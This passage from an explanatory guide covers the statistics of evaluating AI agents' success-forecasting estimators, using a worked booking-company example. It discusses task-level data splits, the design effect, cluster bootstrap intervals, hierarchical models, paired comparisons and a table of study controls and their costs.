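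The company has to make this choice before it sees any results. Two scores, three checkpoints, two rules for unfinished runs, and the option of scoring before or after recalibration already allow 24 comparisons. Someone who chose among them afterwards could probably find one that favoured whichever estimator they preferred.

Two baselines show what the estimators add. One gives every run the base rate of 0.60. The other predicts success from the request alone, using details such as the number of passengers. If the company pooled several steps, it would also need a baseline that uses the step number, but at a single step that baseline is a constant.

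No baseline should use the run's final length. When Lin and colleagues added final length to their step-number baseline for Qwen3.5-9B's ALFWorld runs, the Brier score fell by about 0.165 to almost zero, a score that no real estimator could have beaten.

### Splitting the data by task

Both estimators need curves fitted to labelled runs. The company randomly splits the requests into two halves of 100, fits each curve on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves. All five runs of a request, with all their steps, stay in the same half.

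A split by run would put attempts at the same request in both halves. If the agent begins every attempt at a request similarly, their entropies at step 5 will be almost equal. A flexible curve could then learn from three failed attempts that entropies close to 0.412 mean failure, and correctly forecast the other two. It would look accurate in the study, but this advantage would not carry over to a new customer. This risk is greater for an estimator that learns from the text of the run, because the text identifies the request.

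Published studies don't always split this way. Raghu and colleagues split their 201 τ²-Bench runs individually, sorting the successes and failures separately by identifier and putting alternate runs in opposite halves. If the identifiers list a task's runs together, two successes on one task would usually have ended up in opposite halves. The effect was probably small, because an S-shaped curve fitted to confidence alone can't identify a task. Lin and colleagues resampled whole games to get their ALFWorld intervals, but split the data by run when they fitted the step-number baseline. This is also a minor fault, because a step number doesn't identify a game.

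Recalibration may need only a modest amount of data. Using 300 HotpotQA runs, Lin and colleagues found that a curve fitted to 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three-quarters of random splits, and a curve fitted to 200 almost always did. Each of those runs was on a different question, so 200 runs made up of five runs on each of 40 requests would provide less information.

### What 1,000 runs are worth

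Five runs of one request share its difficulty and tend to succeed or fail together. The within-task correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. The company can estimate it by counting how often two runs of the same request have the same outcome. With a success rate of 60%, two unrelated runs would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If runs of the same request agree 81% of the time, then

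ρ = (0.81 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.6

With m runs per task, this dependence multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here it is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 1,000 runs estimate the success rate only as precisely as 1,000/3.4, or about 294, independent runs would. The standard error of the success rate is 2.9 percentage points, not the 1.5 that the usual formula gives.

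| Design | Runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 200 |
| 200 tasks, 2 runs each | 400 | 250 |
| 200 tasks, 5 runs each | 1,000 | 294 |
| 200 tasks, 50 runs each | 10,000 | 329 |
| 400 tasks, 5 runs each | 2,000 | 588 |

Repeated runs of the same 200 requests can never give more information than 333 independent runs (200/0.6). The company still wants five runs per request, because it can compare good and bad attempts only on requests that have at least one of each. If the requests' success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for varying probabilities, about 79 of the 200 requests will have mixed outcomes after five runs, but only about 38 after two.

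The steps of a run add even less information, because they all share its outcome. If runs averaged 12 steps and the squared errors within a run had a correlation of 0.8, treating the steps as independent observations would make the standard error too small by a factor of about three, before counting the dependence between runs. The error is smaller when runs are short. On HotpotQA, where runs averaged 3.2 steps, Lin and colleagues got an interval of ±0.032 by resampling runs and ±0.027 by resampling steps.

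### Intervals from resampling tasks

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from the data and recomputing the result each time. The company should draw requests, not runs or steps:

1. Draw 200 requests at random with replacement. Keep all five runs of each, all their steps and both estimators' forecasts.
2. Divide the drawn requests into halves, with copies of the same request on the same side, and refit the curves.
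3. Compute both Brier scores at step 5 and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) gives an example of the sampling. Each of its 5,000 draws takes whole tasks and keeps all their matched runs.

Bootstrapping by resampling individual runs would give intervals that are too narrow. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) derives why this happens for data with three levels, and the same reasoning applies to tasks and runs. With 200 tasks and 1,000 runs, the variance of the success rate is the variance between tasks divided by 200, plus the variance between runs of a task divided by 1,000. A bootstrap over runs divides both by 1,000, which makes the tasks' contribution five times too small.

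A variant called the hierarchical bootstrap resamples tasks, then resamples runs within each sampled task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for agents that operate a computer, with a further level for different environment set-ups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as more conservative than the cluster bootstrap, which keeps each task's runs as they are. It would widen the interval for the success rate in the booking study by about 5%, and the interval for a quantity with no within-task correlation by about a third, because it counts the variation between runs twice. With five runs per task, the cluster bootstrap is better.

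Refitting the curves in every draw can matter more than the unit of resampling. When Lin and colleagues kept their fitted curve fixed, the interval for the calibration error of recalibrated confidence was 0.018 to 0.076. Refitting the curve in each draw doubled the interval's width, to 0.017 to 0.133. It also changed two of their conclusions. The step-number baseline's lead over stated confidence in calibration was no longer distinguishable from zero, and stated confidence now had a detectable lead in ranking.

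### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model, such as the beta-binomial, can represent the dependence between runs of the same task. Each task has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and each of its runs succeeds with that probability. For the booking study, a beta distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a within-task correlation of 0.6 has parameters 0.40 and 0.27. If all five runs of a request succeed, its estimated success probability is (5 + 0.40)/(5 + 0.67), or 0.95. If none do, the estimate is 0.07. The model pulls both estimates towards the mean because five runs are too few to establish that a request always succeeds or always fails.

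*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) lists the advantages and drawbacks of such models compared with the bootstrap. These statistical models can include prior knowledge and correlations between tasks or between the models being evaluated, and prior knowledge makes results from a few questions less erratic. But prior knowledge is hard to express as a distribution, and the statistical models can be harder to compute.

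*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, from the ICML 2026 conference, compares four ways of computing intervals:

- naive intervals, which treat all results as independent
- a bootstrap over single items
- a cluster bootstrap
- hierarchical Bayesian generalised linear models, a form of regression that suits outcomes such as success or failure

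The tests covered two question-answering cases and one agent benchmark. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates of performance, which could make two models look significantly different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. The paper provides the hierarchical models in a free software package, HiBayES.

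This supports using a hierarchical model when tasks are few, as in the 50-task airline domain of τ²-Bench. But the agent result doesn't show that the hierarchical model's estimates were more accurate, because its assumptions can make estimates stable by pulling them towards the same value. The comparison also concerned the performance of models and agents, not the quality of uncertainty estimates. With 200 tasks, the cluster bootstrap should be adequate, and it works for any score. A regression can model the Brier difference of each run, but AUROC is harder to model because it is calculated from pairs of runs.

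### Comparing the estimators on the same runs

A hard request tends to give both estimators a bad score, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared variation. Suppose each estimator's Brier score has a standard error of 0.012. The standard error of the difference would be 0.017 if the estimators were scored on separate sets of runs, but 0.009 if they were scored on the same runs and their scores had a correlation of 0.7. Without pairing, the company would need more than three times as many requests to get the same precision.

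The booking company can check the result without a bootstrap by averaging the five differences for each request, which leaves 200 separate observations. If their standard deviation is 0.13, the standard error is 0.13/√200, again 0.009. *HSPR* (2026), which estimates software agents' benchmark scores from fewer tasks, averages repeats in the same way. Its bootstrap resamples agent configurations and keeps the tasks fixed, so its intervals apply to new configurations on the same tasks. The company's interval applies to new requests for the same agent, because its bootstrap resamples requests.

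A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.026. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 1,350 requests. The company should calculate how many requests it needs before it pays for the runs.

The invented results are:

| Forecast at step 5 | Brier, after recalibration | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, same request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
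| Request only | 0.205 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Stated confidence | 0.212 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Action entropy | 0.191 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Entropy beats stated confidence by 0.021 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.039), which answers the question the company set in advance. It beats the request-only predictor by 0.014 (interval −0.006 to 0.034), so the company can't yet tell whether waiting until step 5 is better than sorting the requests at the start. The last column favours entropy, but with about 79 mixed requests, a value near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04.

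The primary comparison needs no correction for multiple tests because it is a single test. For the others, the company can use Holm's method, which sorts the k comparisons by p-value from smallest to largest. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/k, the next below 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until one fails. In Lin and colleagues' 12 comparisons on HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-32B, five of the 95% intervals excluded zero, but only two of the differences remained significant after this correction.

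### A second model or harness

All of these intervals describe one agent. To test whether entropy also performs better for other agents, the company repeats the study with another model on the same requests. Two runs per request are enough for the primary comparison and cost $800. If the within-task correlation is the same, these 400 runs provide as much information as 250 independent runs, close to the 294 in the main study.

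The company first applies the curves from the original agent unchanged, which shows whether they transfer. It then refits them, which shows whether entropy still contains more information than stated confidence when the scale is right. A different harness (the program that runs the tools and builds the prompts) needs its own test, because if the company changed the model and the harness together, it couldn't tell which had caused a different result. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, because their tasks also differed in model and temperature.

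Repeating a study with a different model can change its conclusion, as it did when Lin and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-32B with Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA. The company should therefore report each model's results as well as any average. If it tests several models, it can also repeat the analysis without each one in turn, as *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* does, to see whether a single model produces the whole effect.

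### Two published reporting conventions

Raghu et al. and Lin et al. both recommend that such a report include forecasts made during the run and give a proper score alongside measures of ranking and calibration.

| | Raghu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | The Trajectory Proper Score (TPS) | Pooled calibration error (TC-ECE), with a Brier score and AUROC |
| Baseline | Base rate, in their experiments | Step number, without the final length |
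| Differences between steps | Weights fixed in advance | Signed gap and number of runs at each step |
| Unfinished runs | Weight by the measured chance of success, or assume failure and say so | Disable stopping rules that the estimator controls, or correct for them |
| Intervals | No rule, though their experiments use a paired bootstrap | Resample whole runs and refit the curves |
| Disclosure | Recalibration, weights, censoring assumption and exclusions | Binning rule, baseline features and sizes of the groups |

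The main disagreement is over whether a single score should decide which estimator is better. If stated confidence had the lower calibration error and entropy the better TPS, then by their conventions Raghu and colleagues would favour entropy, while Lin and colleagues would report the conflict. A company that has to choose an estimator needs a primary score, but it also needs the calibration gap at each step to catch late overconfidence. The two conventions are compatible here, and the booking study uses parts of both.

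Lin and colleagues go further on decisions. If an estimate triggers interventions, they want the report to include what happened after those interventions.

Neither convention requires a human check of the outcome labels, a comparison of attempts at the same task, or a split by task, and neither gives a rule for how many tasks a study needs. Lin and colleagues warn against generalising from one configuration, but neither convention requires a second model for a general claim.

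### Controls and their costs

The costs below are for the booking study.

| Threat | Control | Cost | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and label refer to different events | Define F_t and tell the agent the limit | Almost none | The definition, the prompt and the limit |
| Wrong labels | Staff check one run per request | $1,000 | Errors among accepted and rejected runs, and any link to confidence |
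| Missing or excluded runs | A rule for every ending, written in advance | None if the limit matches deployment, otherwise continuations | Number of runs with each ending |
| Choosing a favourable score | One primary score, with Holm's method for the rest | None | The plan and every comparison made |
| Wrong probability scale | A proper score before and after recalibration | Labelled runs | Both scores and the base rate's score |
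| Difficulty mistaken for information about the run | Request-only baseline and five runs per request | $1,600 more than one run each | AUROC within requests, and how many had mixed outcomes |
| Run length as a hidden clue | Fixed checkpoints and a step-number baseline | Almost none | Score, signed gap and number of runs at each step |
| Leaks during recalibration | Split by task | None | The splitting rule |
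| Intervals that are too narrow | Resample tasks and refit the curves | Computing time | Number of tasks, within-task correlation and interval |
| A result specific to one agent | Second model, two runs per request | $800 | Results for each model |
| Forecasts that don't improve decisions | Random help for flagged runs | About $35,000 for 350 assisted runs | Success with and without help |

A company with little money should keep every control that costs almost nothing, including the definition of F_t, the rule for endings, the primary score, the two simple baselines, and splitting and resampling by task. It should also keep some of the label check, because more runs can't correct a faulty script. Fifty checked runs would cost $250 and could reveal a fault that affects many requests, though not a rare one.

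If the company needs to do fewer runs, it should reduce the runs per request before it reduces the number of requests. For $800, running each of 200 requests twice gives as much information as 250 independent runs, while running each of 80 requests five times gives only as much as 118. However, a study of whether to stop a run halfway needs several attempts at each request. The company can postpone the second model if it claims nothing about other agents. It can also postpone the trial of random help, but until it runs that trial, it will know only that entropy predicts failures better, not whether passing the bookings flagged by entropy to staff saves money.
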